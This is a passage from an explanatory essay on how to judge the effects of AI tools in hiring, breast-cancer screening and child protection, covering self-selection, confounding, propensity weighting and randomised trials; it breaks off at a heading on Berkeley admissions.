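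Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. When everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 candidates with stronger CVs lost their places. In the worst pairing, these candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop, while the 25 with weaker CVs used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 more of the stronger candidates then lost their places, so the difference in writing tools roughly doubled the number.

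Measured features of the text accounted for nearly all the differences between writers, and evaluators rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most. A well-targeted letter was not evidence of ability here, because the candidate was the same whichever model wrote it. Some applicants will also use a free model because they cannot afford a better one. The study is limited because the researchers assigned candidates to jobs they had not applied for, and no human recruiter checked which candidates were strong.

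Both studies show that scores respond to the writing tool, which can create the imbalance in the omitted-variable formula, but neither followed applicants into jobs, so they do not measure the effect of that imbalance. If people who pay for better writing tools also pay for interview coaching, a screening tool that favours their letters will get credit for the effects of the coaching. If those people do no better than other applicants, the preference makes the score a worse guide to whom to hire.

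## Comparisons of tools in everyday use

A clinic that is thinking of buying a tool wants to know the effect of using it. Comparing cases where people used the tool with cases where they did not can mislead, because the decision to use it may depend on facts that affect the outcome anyway. Two large breast-screening programmes had this problem. Women in the United States decided whether to pay for an AI review, and radiologists in Germany decided which software to open.

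### A review that women paid for

The American results appear in *Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography*, a conference abstract from DeepHealth, which sells AI for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). Over 12 months, ten practices offered the paid review to 747,604 women who came for screening, and 23% enrolled. Software checked each enrolled woman's images, and another radiologist looked at them if the software and the first radiologist disagreed.

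| | Enrolled | Not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.95 | 4.15 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Recalls that proved to be cancer | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The detection rate was 43% higher among enrolled women, and it was higher at all ten practices, so the difference can't be due only to enrolment being higher at practices with more cancer. But women at every practice chose whether to enrol, so self-selection could have raised the rate among enrolled women at each one. The abstract attributes the difference to a combination of the AI programme and self-selection, but doesn't say how much is due to each.

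The Radiological Society of North America's press release for the same research, *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), divides the 43% higher cancer detection rate among enrolled women into two parts. It attributes 21% to the AI programme and the other 22% to higher-risk women enrolling more often, but gives no method. Its first sentence also describes enrolled women as 21% more likely to have cancer detected, which is the estimate of the AI's share rather than the observed difference.

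### How to split the 43%

Splitting the gap requires the detection rate that enrolled women would have had without the AI, which nobody observed. One way to estimate it is to use recorded risk factors. Suppose that, without AI, radiologists find cancer in 8 of every 1,000 high-risk women and 3 of every 1,000 others. The rate of 4.15 among women who did not enrol then implies that 23% of them were high-risk, because 3 + 5 × 0.23 = 4.15. If 38% of the enrolled women were high-risk, their rate without AI would have been 3 + 5 × 0.38, or 4.9. Their higher risk multiplies the rate by 4.9 ÷ 4.15, or 1.18, and the AI programme multiplies it by 5.95 ÷ 4.9, or 1.21. The product of these two factors is 1.43, the full ratio between the two groups' rates.

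The effects of AI and self-selection multiply, so an AI effect of 21% leaves 18% for self-selection, not 22%. The press release's figures add up to 43 only if both are percentages of the rate among women who did not enrol. In that case, higher risk raises the rate from 4.15 to 5.06, and the AI raises it from 5.06 to 5.95, an improvement of only 17.5%. It is unclear from the release which baseline the 21% uses.

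This method credits the AI with any part of the gap that comes from risk missing from the records. A woman who has felt a lump, or whose sister has just been diagnosed, has a reason to pay for a second look, but neither fact may be in her record. In the example, if 59% of enrolled women were really high-risk, self-selection would explain the whole gap.

Another method avoids the question of who enrolled by counting all the cancers a practice finds. Self-selection moves women between the two groups but doesn't change the total. If the AI raised detection by 21% among the 23% who enrolled, the practices' overall rate would have risen from about 4.33 to 4.56 per 1,000. Comparing that rate with the year before could reveal the rise, but ordinary year-to-year changes might easily hide or produce a difference of 5%.

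The fee may also have selected for women who could afford it. RadNet, the chain of imaging centres that owns DeepHealth, now charges $40 for the review, according to Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening*. A similar charge of $45 for 3D mammograms deterred some women in California, where use of the scans rose from 83.7% to 91.5% when the charge ended (HealthDay, 2025). Ethnic minorities and people who did not speak English benefited particularly, according to UCLA Health's *Removing out-of-pocket fee improves access to 3D mammography*.

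No measure of income appears in the abstract or the press release on the AI programme, and it is hard to guess which way income would bias the result. Women who can easily afford the fee may attend screening more regularly, which would leave fewer cancers to find at each visit and make the AI's benefit look smaller than it is.

### The same kind of review without a fee

DeepHealth also has a study, ASSURE, in which women did not choose whether to have the AI review. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports its results from 109 American screening sites. The paper was published after the self-pay results, but its data are from 2021 and 2022, before RadNet began selling the review. According to RadNet's *Landmark Nature Health Study* (2025), all patients received the AI review at no extra charge, to avoid selection bias.

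The comparison group was earlier patients at the same sites, who had 370,692 exams from September 2021 to May 2022, before the sites started using the AI. The AI group had 208,891 exams from August to December 2022, after a two-month learning period. The same 96 radiologists read exams in both periods.

Detection rose from 4.59 to 5.58 cancers per 1,000 exams, an increase of 21.6% (95% confidence interval 12.9% to 31.0%). The recall rate rose by 0.6 percentage points to 11.1%. That is about one more cancer detected for every six additional recalls, compared with one for every 23 recalls before the AI. Radiologists would be unlikely to do so well just by recalling women more readily. The gain in detection increased from 0.99 to 1.29 cancers per 1,000 exams, with a wide interval of 0.35 to 2.23, after adjustment for age, race and ethnicity, breast density and radiologist.

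This design rules out the women's own choice as an explanation, but anything else that changed between the two periods could still confound the result. The earlier period includes winter and spring and the later one does not, so the women who came may have differed. Comparing only the September-to-December screens from both years would be a simple check. The adjustment also left out family history and the time since a woman's last mammogram. The time since the last mammogram could matter so soon after the pandemic, because a woman who returns after missing a screen has had longer to develop a cancer. ASSURE overstates the AI's benefit if more such women returned in late 2022, and understates it if more returned in the earlier period.

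The gain may also shrink with time. In its first months of use, a more sensitive method can find cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found a year later, which leaves fewer to find at the next screen.

ASSURE also tested a second human review along with the software. When the AI rated an exam as suspicious and the radiologist had not recalled the woman, a breast specialist reviewed the exam. This happened in 8% of exams, and practice leaders chose the specialists for their experience and performance. Louis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the software's contribution from that of the second review. Separating them would require the specialists to also re-read an equal number of exams chosen in some other way.

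ASSURE makes the press release's 21% more plausible if the AI helps women who pay for it as much as it helped women overall. Dividing the self-pay ratio of 1.43 by ASSURE's 1.216 leaves a factor of 1.18 for self-selection. But this is hardly independent confirmation, since both studies come from the same company and it is unclear from the press release whether the researchers took the 21% from ASSURE.

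In MedTech Spectrum's *Scaling AI in Mammography* (2026), RadNet's chief science officer says the programme has screened more than 1.5 million women since 2023 and found over 1,000 additional cancers. That is about 0.7 per 1,000 women, well below the raw gap of 1.8 per 1,000 in the self-pay data, so RadNet does not seem to credit the programme with the whole gap. The interview does not explain how RadNet counted the additional cancers.

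### Radiologists who chose their own software

Women in the German study, PRAIM, paid no fee and did not know whether AI would be used. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In Germany, two radiologists read each exam independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman.

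The Berlin company Vara supplied viewing software with two AI features. It tagged the least suspicious exams, 57% of the total, as normal. It showed an alert for the most suspicious 1.5%, but only after a radiologist had judged the exam unsuspicious. Radiologists could use this viewer or their usual software for any exam. An exam was in the AI group if at least one of its radiologists submitted a report through Vara's viewer.

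| | Raw, with AI | Raw, without AI | Adjusted, with AI | Adjusted, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that proved to be cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Before adjustment, the AI group had 8% more cancers detected but 16% more recalls, and a smaller share of those recalls proved to be cancer. A health official might reasonably have called that a poor trade-off. After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and a larger share of recalls proved to be cancer. The recall rate was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

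### The normal tag explains only part of the change

Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read all the exams tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once, which Vara's viewer could not do at first, and because suspicious cases were easier to discuss together when everyone had used the same viewer.

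As a result, 59% of the AI group's exams had a normal tag, compared with 53% in the control group. Of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found, all but 45 were in exams without the tag, so the control group started with more cancers to find. By a rough calculation from these counts, an AI system that had no effect on detection would have appeared to find about 13% fewer cancers. Eisemann and colleagues published a spreadsheet showing the same effect, in which AI use of 61.7% in one set of exams and 66.8% in another is enough to create a 13.6% difference in detection.

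It would be natural to blame the same habit for the reversal in recalls, but the study's published counts show otherwise.

| Rates per 1,000 exams | Recalls with AI | Recalls without AI | Cancers with AI | Cancers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 12.3 | 10.8 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Not tagged normal | 91.6 | 69.9 | 15.7 | 12.5 |

Recalls were more common with AI whether or not the exam had the tag. Adjusting for the tag alone, so that both groups have the same mix of tags as the whole study, gives recall rates of 46.6 with AI and 36.4 without, a wider gap than in the raw data. The same adjustment raises the AI's advantage in cancer detection from 8% to about 23%.

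The study's main analysis adjusted for only one other variable, the reader set, which is the particular two or three radiologists who read an exam (there were 547 sets). The drop in the AI group's recall rate must therefore come from this adjustment. Some radiologists recall more women than others, and those who recall more seem to have used the AI viewer more.

### The causal graph

Eisemann and colleagues justified these two adjustments with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In simplified form, a cancer makes a normal tag less likely, and the tag influences which viewer a radiologist uses. A cancer must also be present to be detected. These arrows create a roundabout path between using the AI and finding cancer. The reader set creates another, because radiologists differ in how much they like AI and how skilled they are.

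Nobody can adjust for cancer itself, since some cancers go undetected. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, adjusting for the tag is enough if cancer influences the choice of viewer only through the tag. The software assigned the tag before anyone chose a viewer, so the tag cannot be a mediator. The graph implies 12 statistical independences, and the data were consistent with all of them.

The critical assumption is that a cancer affects the choice of viewer only through the exam's tag. A radiologist might open an untagged exam in Vara's viewer, notice something worrying and move to the usual software for a closer look. If the other radiologist also used the usual software, the exam would count as a control. Cancers would then collect in the control group for a reason that the tag doesn't capture, and the study would understate the AI's benefit.

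A second difficulty is that some exams in the control group were not read entirely without the AI. A radiologist who switched software because an exam lacked the normal tag had already received a hint from it.

### Propensity scores and overlap weighting

Many combinations of the 547 reader sets and two kinds of tag contain few exams, so Eisemann and colleagues used *propensity scores*. An exam's propensity score is the estimated chance that it would be in the AI group, given its reader set and tag.

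In an invented example of how the scores work, each of two pairs of radiologists reads 10,000 exams. The example omits the tags for simplicity.

| | Exams with AI | Recalls per 1,000 | Exams without AI | Recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious pair | 8,000 | 58 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Relaxed pair | 4,000 | 28 | 6,000 | 30 |
| Total | 12,000 | 48 | 8,000 | 37.5 |

AI lowers the recall rate by 2 per 1,000 for each pair, yet the overall rate is 10.5 per 1,000 higher with AI. This Simpson's reversal happens because the cautious pair uses AI more.

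The propensity score is 0.8 for the cautious pair's exams and 0.4 for the relaxed pair's. *Overlap weighting* weights each exam by its chance of having been in the other group. The cautious pair's 8,000 exams with AI count 0.2 each and its 2,000 exams without AI count 0.8 each, so each group has a weighted total of 1,600. For the relaxed pair, each total is 2,400. The weighted recall rates are 40 with AI and 42 without, which restores the true difference of 2.

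A pair that used AI for every exam would get a weight of zero. A pair that used it for 98% of 10,000 exams would count as 196 exams on each side, while a pair that split the same number evenly would count as 2,500 on each side. Inverse propensity weighting, an older method, would instead count each of the 98% pair's 200 exams without AI 50 times, so a few unusual cases could distort the result. Eisemann and colleagues found similar results with that method after excluding extreme scores, and also when they directly compared exams with the same reader set and tag.

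Overlap weighting is a sensible choice here, but the adjusted figures mostly describe radiologists who moved between the two viewers. In PRAIM, adjustment lowered the AI group's recall rate from 44.5 to 37.4 per 1,000 and barely changed the control group's. A likely reason is that some reader sets that nearly always used AI also recalled many women, and the weighting gave them little influence. These readers may always have been cautious, or heavy use of AI may have made them so. The PRAIM data cannot show which, because these reader sets read too few exams without AI. The distinction matters for a hospital that plans to use AI for every exam.

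### The change of plan

Eisemann and colleagues had not planned this analysis. During data collection, they learned from feedback sessions with radiologists that the tag sometimes influenced the choice of viewer. They then tried several statistical methods on simulated data with a known effect. Only overlap weighting with a simple regression was both unbiased and sensitive enough.

The researchers changed their analysis plan because of how radiologists worked, and the simulations let them choose a method without looking at the real result. This makes the change less worrying than changes to analysis plans often are. However, a simulation can only test for the biases that its designers build into it. *Code & supporting documents* (Eisemann and Baltus, 2024), the public record of the study's code, shows that the researchers added the causal graph analysis in October 2024, during the third round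 of journal revisions. They may therefore have used the graph more to defend their choice of variables than to make it.

### What the placebo test can rule out

As a further check, Eisemann and colleagues reran the analysis after replacing AI use with a placebo, a made-up intervention that could not help anyone find cancer. The placebo's average effect was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, and they concluded that no confounding remained.

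That conclusion is too strong. A placebo test can expose a method that produces spurious effects. If the placebo depends on the tag and the reader set in the same way the real choice did, the test can also show that the weighting removes the influence of those two variables. But the placebo is unrelated to unrecorded facts, such as a radiologist's first impression of an image, which could bias the real estimate even if the placebo's effect stayed at zero.

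A negative control, an outcome that the choice of viewer could not affect, would test for such facts more directly. The study's published counts allow a rough version of this test. According to the notes that Eisemann and colleagues published with their data, the software tagged every exam, whichever viewer the radiologists used. The counts show that it also scored control exams against its alert threshold. Among exams without a normal tag, 3.74% in the AI group and 3.34% in the control group were above that threshold. The difference is too large to be chance, and the choice of viewer could not have caused it.

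Even among exams with the same tag, the AI group had more of the highly suspicious ones, which may account for part of its higher detection rate. If radiologists had moved worrying exams to their usual software, the bias would have been in the opposite direction. Adjusting for the reader set may remove the imbalance, for example if the sites that used AI most also saw more cancer. Vara's updates to its models during the study could also have contributed. The data are public, so other researchers could repeat this check with the full weighting.

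### Comparing an exam with itself

Some evidence depends much less on who chose to use AI. Vara's alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged an exam unsuspicious, so the radiologist's first opinion serves as the comparison. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women whose exams they reconsidered had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist may have found some of the same exams suspicious. Radiologists who know that an alert will follow may also look less carefully the first time.

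de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, built a whole study on this idea. In north-east Scotland, radiologists read the exams of 10,889 women without seeing any AI results. The AI then picked out 1,345 women whom they had not recalled, and radiologists reviewed those exams again. They found 11 more cancers in addition to the original 106, or 1 more per 1,000 women. This design can only add cancers, and some of the 11 might have turned up in any further review. Four of them had already gone to a second round of discussion before the AI was involved.

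ASSURE, PRAIM and the Scottish study all found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, even though their comparison groups were formed differently. Their agreement is better evidence than any of the three alone. The MASAI trial tested the same question by assigning women to groups at random.

Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients. In PRAIM, of the 1.0 additional cancers found per 1,000, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never cause harm. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

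### The companies' part in the studies

The companies that make these tools were closely involved in evaluating them. Vara paid for PRAIM and helped design the study, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and the data came from Vara's own quality-assurance database. Researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, and Vara staff reviewed it.

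DeepHealth's role in the American work was larger. Seven of ASSURE's nine authors were DeepHealth employees or shareholders, and the other two were paid consultants. DeepHealth's parent company sells the review that ASSURE evaluated. The self-pay study's lead and senior authors also work for DeepHealth.

Company involvement does not make a result wrong, but all these analyses required judgements, such as which months to compare or how to divide a 43% gap. PRAIM published its data and code, so outsiders can check whether different judgements change the result. ASSURE's data and code belong to DeepHealth and are not available to outsiders.

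## Randomised trials: what they settle and what they leave open

In the breast-screening programmes above, women or radiologists chose whether AI was used. A randomised trial assigns AI use by chance, so the groups being compared (the trial's *arms*) start with similar backgrounds. This removes the confounding that adjustment often leaves. However, a trial measures the effect of using AI, and a background advantage can still produce most of that effect.

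### What a coin toss balances

Suppose the invented firm tosses a coin for each of its 1,000 applicants to split them into two halves. About 40% of each half will have a referral, and the two shares will typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance. Since a referral adds 37.5 points to the pass rate, a difference of that size shifts the comparison of pass rates by about 1 point. Income, coaching, ambition and anything else about the applicants, recorded or not, will also differ between the halves only by chance. The standard error already allows for these chance differences, which shrink as the trial grows.

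In one half, the firm interviews the 250 applicants the tool recommends, and their expected pass rate is 49%. In the other, it interviews 250 drawn by lot, and their expected pass rate is 37.5%. The 11.5-point difference is a real effect of using the tool instead of a lottery, but most of it arises because 64% of the tool's picks have a referral, compared with 40% of those drawn by lot. The overall pass rate is 40 points higher for referred applicants than for others, so this accounts for 9.6 of the 11.5 points. The other 1.9 points come from picking better candidates among people with the same referral status. The coin toss balanced the applicants in the two halves, but the tool then chose whom to interview in its half.

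The effect of using the tool also depends on what it replaces, so a reader needs to know what the researchers assigned at random and what they compared.

### Five papers, six comparisons

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested software that screens résumés. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues) and *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cover AI interviews. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. Another paper called *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a risk score for children reported to child-protection services.

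| Trial | Assigned at random | Comparison | Background facts examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill | About 800 applicants the algorithm approved | Automatic interview, or usual human screening | Referral, college, experience |
| Aka and colleagues, report | Applicants who had finished an AI interview | Recruiter sees AI report and résumé, or résumé only | Résumé score, age, gender |
| Aka and colleagues, whole process | 34,493 applicants | AI interview before the recruiter's choice, or résumé screening | Age, experience, degrees |
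| Jabarian and Henkel | 67,056 applications | AI interviewer, human interviewer, or applicant's choice | Main results pool everyone |
| Gommers and colleagues | 105,934 women | AI-supported reading, or standard double reading | Age, breast density |
| Grimon and Mills | 4,681 children, by household | Staff see the risk score, or do not | Race, ethnicity, sex, low income |

### Candidates whom screeners would have turned away

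Cowgill's algorithm used several hundred thousand past applications to a large company to learn which kinds of applicant had received offers. It then scored about 40,000 new applications for software-engineering jobs and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A randomly selected half of these automatically received an interview, and the rest went through normal human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

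Screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 candidates anyway, and another fifth withdrew. The automatic interview therefore made a difference only for the remaining 30%, whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected. Cowgill divides the additional offers by the additional interviews to get a pass rate of 37% for this group. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more code per day than other hires.

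Only the 37% comes directly from the random draw. The comparison with candidates whom both approved involves different people, so differences in background could affect it. But according to Cowgill, the gains came mainly from applicants without the usual advantages of a referral, an elite degree or earlier experience. Referrals normally help applicants get offers, so lacking one cannot explain why these candidates did well. How much each group contributed is unknown, because the 2020 draft has only a heading for that analysis.

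Cowgill attributes this result to past screeners' inconsistency. They preferred people with conventional credentials but sometimes let others through, and the algorithm learned from those others' successes to recommend similar people. Perfectly consistent screeners would have left no such evidence, and the algorithm would have copied their bias. A firm whose recruiters never interview anyone without a referral should therefore not expect Cowgill's result.

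### Applicants who dropped out

The first version of *Better Together* reported a trial of a whole hiring process. micro1, which makes the AI interviewer, advertised a job for a junior programmer. Two of the paper's authors work for micro1 or are affiliated with it. The trial randomly assigned 25,536 applicants to a track with a 30-to-40-minute AI interview and 8,957 to ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each track. A hiring manager who did not know which track each finalist came from then passed 54% of those from the AI track and 34% of the others.

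That 20-point difference reflects 19 passes in one track and 12 in the other. When Aka and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the track labels among the finalists, a difference this large appeared by chance about 15% of the time.

Only a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview finished it, and in practice recruiters ignored everyone else. Five months later, 21.1% of those who had finished the interview but failed it had found a new job, compared with 16.0% of those who never finished. So people who finish a long interview seem to be more motivated or searching harder for work, which would probably help them with a human interviewer too. Résumé scores, experience and other recorded facts explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so adjusting for them would barely reduce this advantage. The AI track also had nearly three times as many applicants, and the best 35 of a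 larger pool tend to be stronger. In the researchers' simulations, the larger pool accounts for 0 to 4.5 points.

A firm that adopts the whole process will get both the drop-out and the report, so the effect of using it includes both. But they make the 20-point gain a poor measure of how well the AI judges talent, since a tedious application form might have produced some of the same gain.

The current version adds a trial without this problem. Every candidate in it had already finished an AI interview for one of four junior technical jobs. Recruiters in one arm saw the AI's report and the résumé, while those in the other saw only the résumé. About 46% of finalists passed in the first arm and 29% in the second. The difference is 17.5 points, with a standard error of 8.5, and one at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But each recruiter worked in only one arm, so more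 skilful recruiters in the first arm could explain part of the difference.

Adjusting for résumé score, job, age and gender raises the estimate to 28.7 points, but the unadjusted figure is the better measure of the effect of using the report. Seeing the report led recruiters to choose people with weaker résumés. The finalists' résumé scores are therefore a mediator, and holding them constant hides a disadvantage for firms that use the report. The researchers had no data on personal referrals or family income. Random assignment should have balanced both among the applicants, but nobody can tell whether the report led recruiters towards people with referrals or higher family incomes.

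Jabarian and Henkel dealt with drop-out by counting everyone who had been randomly assigned. Their study covered 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, of which 67,056 were eligible. In the AI arm, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI, and the voice agent had technical difficulties with 7%. Even with these people included, 9.73% of the AI arm received an offer, compared with 8.70% of the human arm. Job starts were 18% higher in the AI arm, and one-month retention was 17% higher. In the current version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no fall in the productivity of the people hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that the trial covers one recruitment provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

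In a third arm, applicants could choose their interviewer. The 78% who picked the AI had lower language and analytical test scores than those who picked a human, so comparing these groups without random assignment would have made the AI interviewer look worse than it was. Self-selection had the opposite effect in mammography, where women's choice to pay for an AI review made that review look better than it was.

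### Decision-makers who know about the AI

Human recruiters made every hiring decision in Jabarian and Henkel's trial, and they knew whether an AI had conducted the interview. They gave AI-led interviews higher scores. If they were more lenient towards these interviews, the extra offers would reflect lower standards rather than better information. The later outcomes make this less likely. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI arm were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to be in it a month later, whereas lower standards should have reduced both rates. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the type of interview influenced who received an offer, so the two groups who accepted may differ in background.

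A visible recommendation can change people's judgements considerably. In Cowgill's trial, screeners who did not know the algorithm's choice wanted to interview 60% of the approved candidates who had not withdrawn, while screeners who knew it wanted to interview 85%. A pass from an interviewer who has seen the AI's report may therefore partly reflect deference to it. Aka and colleagues kept the report from the hiring managers in both trials. They could not guarantee that managers were unaware of its contents in the historical data behind their largest gains in AUC, because some recruiters may have told them.

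The problem is greater when the outcome is a decision that the score can influence. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports about children in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care. A score designed to predict foster care would look more accurate after such a change, even if it had become no better at identifying children in danger. Baron and colleagues also found fewer later reports of maltreatment, which is better evidence of a benefit, though a report depends on someone noticing the maltreatment and calling.

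### Outcomes for the people nobody selected

Grimon and Mills avoided that dependence by using hospital records. In the Colorado county they studied, teams of social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they choose about 30%. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. The trial randomly assigned households to have these scores shown to staff or hidden. The hospital records come from the whole state and include children in families that staff did not investigate, which largely avoids the selective-labels problem.

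Children whose scores were available to staff had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.07). They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). The January 2025 version of *Better Together* reported a 29% reduction in injury admissions, so the estimate is sensitive to the details of the analysis.

How the score helped is less clear. Staff did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. They already had access to nearly all the information behind the score. Grimon and Mills conclude from notes of team discussions that the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the current allegation. If so, a plain summary of that history might have helped just as much. Using the score could then have a large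 effect even if the score's own signal were small.

The researchers also split the results by background. In the control group, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children all had more harmful hospital visits than other children. Access to the score seemed to reduce these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which came from a software error.

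Comparing effects between groups takes a much larger trial than estimating the overall effect. If researchers divide a trial into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has about twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would take roughly four times as many people. A trial that finds no difference in effect between, say, referred and unreferred applicants may therefore be too small to show one.

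Breast screening raises the same problem of unseen outcomes, because a missed cancer is not apparent at first. Gommers and colleagues therefore waited for *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This narrowly met the trial's aim of showing that AI was not more than 20% worse, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

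Sensitivity, the share of all recorded cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both arms. Together with the interval cancer rates, the sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, out of 8.0 recorded, and about 5.0 without, out of 6.7. Random assignment gives both arms about the same number of actual cancers, so the control group probably had roughly as many as the AI group, including some that nobody had found by the end of follow-up. Some of these would have caused symptoms later, and others might never have done so. Finding either kind at screening raises sensitivity, which would have risen to about 78% with AI even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

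The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, so the advantage of easier-to-read breasts does not explain it. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it.

### Tools tested together with a new way of working

In MASAI, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each exam, and it also helped them detect cancers. The trial measured the combined effect of both changes. That is enough for a health service that plans to introduce the whole system, but one that wants to keep two radiologists for every exam cannot tell from the trial how much of the benefit it would get.

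In the human arm of Jabarian and Henkel's trial, the recruiter who conducted an interview also judged it, while in the AI arm, the AI conducted the interview and a recruiter judged it. The AI arm therefore combined AI interviewing with a separation of the two jobs. Some of the gain could come from the separation, which a firm could achieve without AI by having recruiters judge each other's interviews. An additional arm that did this would show whether the separation contributed to the gain.

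### Designs that isolate the score

In the simplest design, researchers calculate a score for every case but show it for only a random half. The difference in outcomes between the halves gives the effect of using the scores. In the half with hidden scores, researchers can also check how well the score predicts outcomes it could not have influenced. Grimon and Mills did both, and the hidden scores did predict harmful hospital visits. Adding background facts to this second analysis would show how much the score adds to them. Aka and colleagues did a similar calculation for the 140 finalists in their trial of the report. The AUC rose from 0.64 with résumé scores and other recorded facts to 0.73 when the AI's ratings were added. But that sample includes people whom recruiters chose because of the report and leaves out everyone who did not become a finalist.

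To cover the rest, a firm has to admit some people regardless of their score. Cowgill's automatic interviews did this for candidates above the algorithm's threshold, so the human screeners could be tested. Their ratings predicted who would pass, but did not improve the prediction once the algorithm's score was known. The algorithm was not tested as strictly, because no candidates below its threshold received automatic interviews.

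The invented firm could choose applicants at random to interview, then compare those the tool recommended with those it didn't within each referral group. It would need about 3,000 interviews for an 80% chance of detecting the tool's 5-point signal.

A trial can also compare the tool with a simple rule based on background facts. None of the five papers includes such an arm, but Cowgill estimates that a formula with only a few variables could deliver 70% to 90% of the algorithm's productivity benefit, although finding the right formula may require building the full algorithm first.

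If the invented firm invites all 400 referred applicants, letting the tool fill the last 100 places instead of drawing lots raises the overall pass rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A trial comparing the two complete policies would need about 80,000 interviews in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The firm would need far fewer if it randomised only the places that the policies fill differently. Unreferred applicants pass 25% of the time if the tool recommends them and 21.5% if the firm draws them by lot, and about 2,300 interviews in each arm would be enough to detect that difference. Cowgill likewise argues that the cases on which humans and algorithms disagree are the most informative.

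Admitting people at random is not always acceptable. Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they had to estimate how it would have performed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* develops quasi-experimental methods for bail decisions, where courts see only some of the outcomes. It finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Such methods need stronger assumptions than a trial does.

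### Where trials and observational studies agree

Agreement is closest in breast screening. MASAI's figures imply about 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with about 1 in PRAIM, ASSURE and the Scottish study. Those three studies used AI differently from MASAI, so an exact match would be surprising. The raw difference in the self-pay programme is higher, at 1.8, as one would expect if women at greater risk were more likely to pay.

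In hiring, both the trials and the follow-up by Avery and colleagues found that AI interviews can produce useful information. The follow-up could not rule out hidden advantages such as personal contacts. The trials rule out differences in these advantages between the applicants who entered each arm, but the AI could still favour people who have them. Cowgill's result is the best evidence that an algorithm can find good candidates who lack the usual advantages, but it concerns résumé screening at a single firm.

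The evidence on child protection is less consistent. Grimon and Mills cite before-and-after studies in which racial disparities in interventions fell after agencies introduced an algorithm. Their own trial also suggests a reduction among children with low risk scores, but it included only 170 Black children. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. In the two trials, staff responded differently to high scores. Supervisors in Northampton County intervened more often with high-scoring children, while the Colorado teams did not investigate them more often. An agency could not have foreseen either response from knowing only how accurately a score predicts harm.

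## Audits of group differences

An audit of group differences tests whether a tool or an institution treats one group, such as women, differently from another. Auditors usually start by comparing selection rates, but this comparison has the same weakness as a vendor's raw gap, because the groups may differ in other ways before anyone is selected. The auditor must also decide whether those differences are an innocent explanation or part of the unfairness.

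### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

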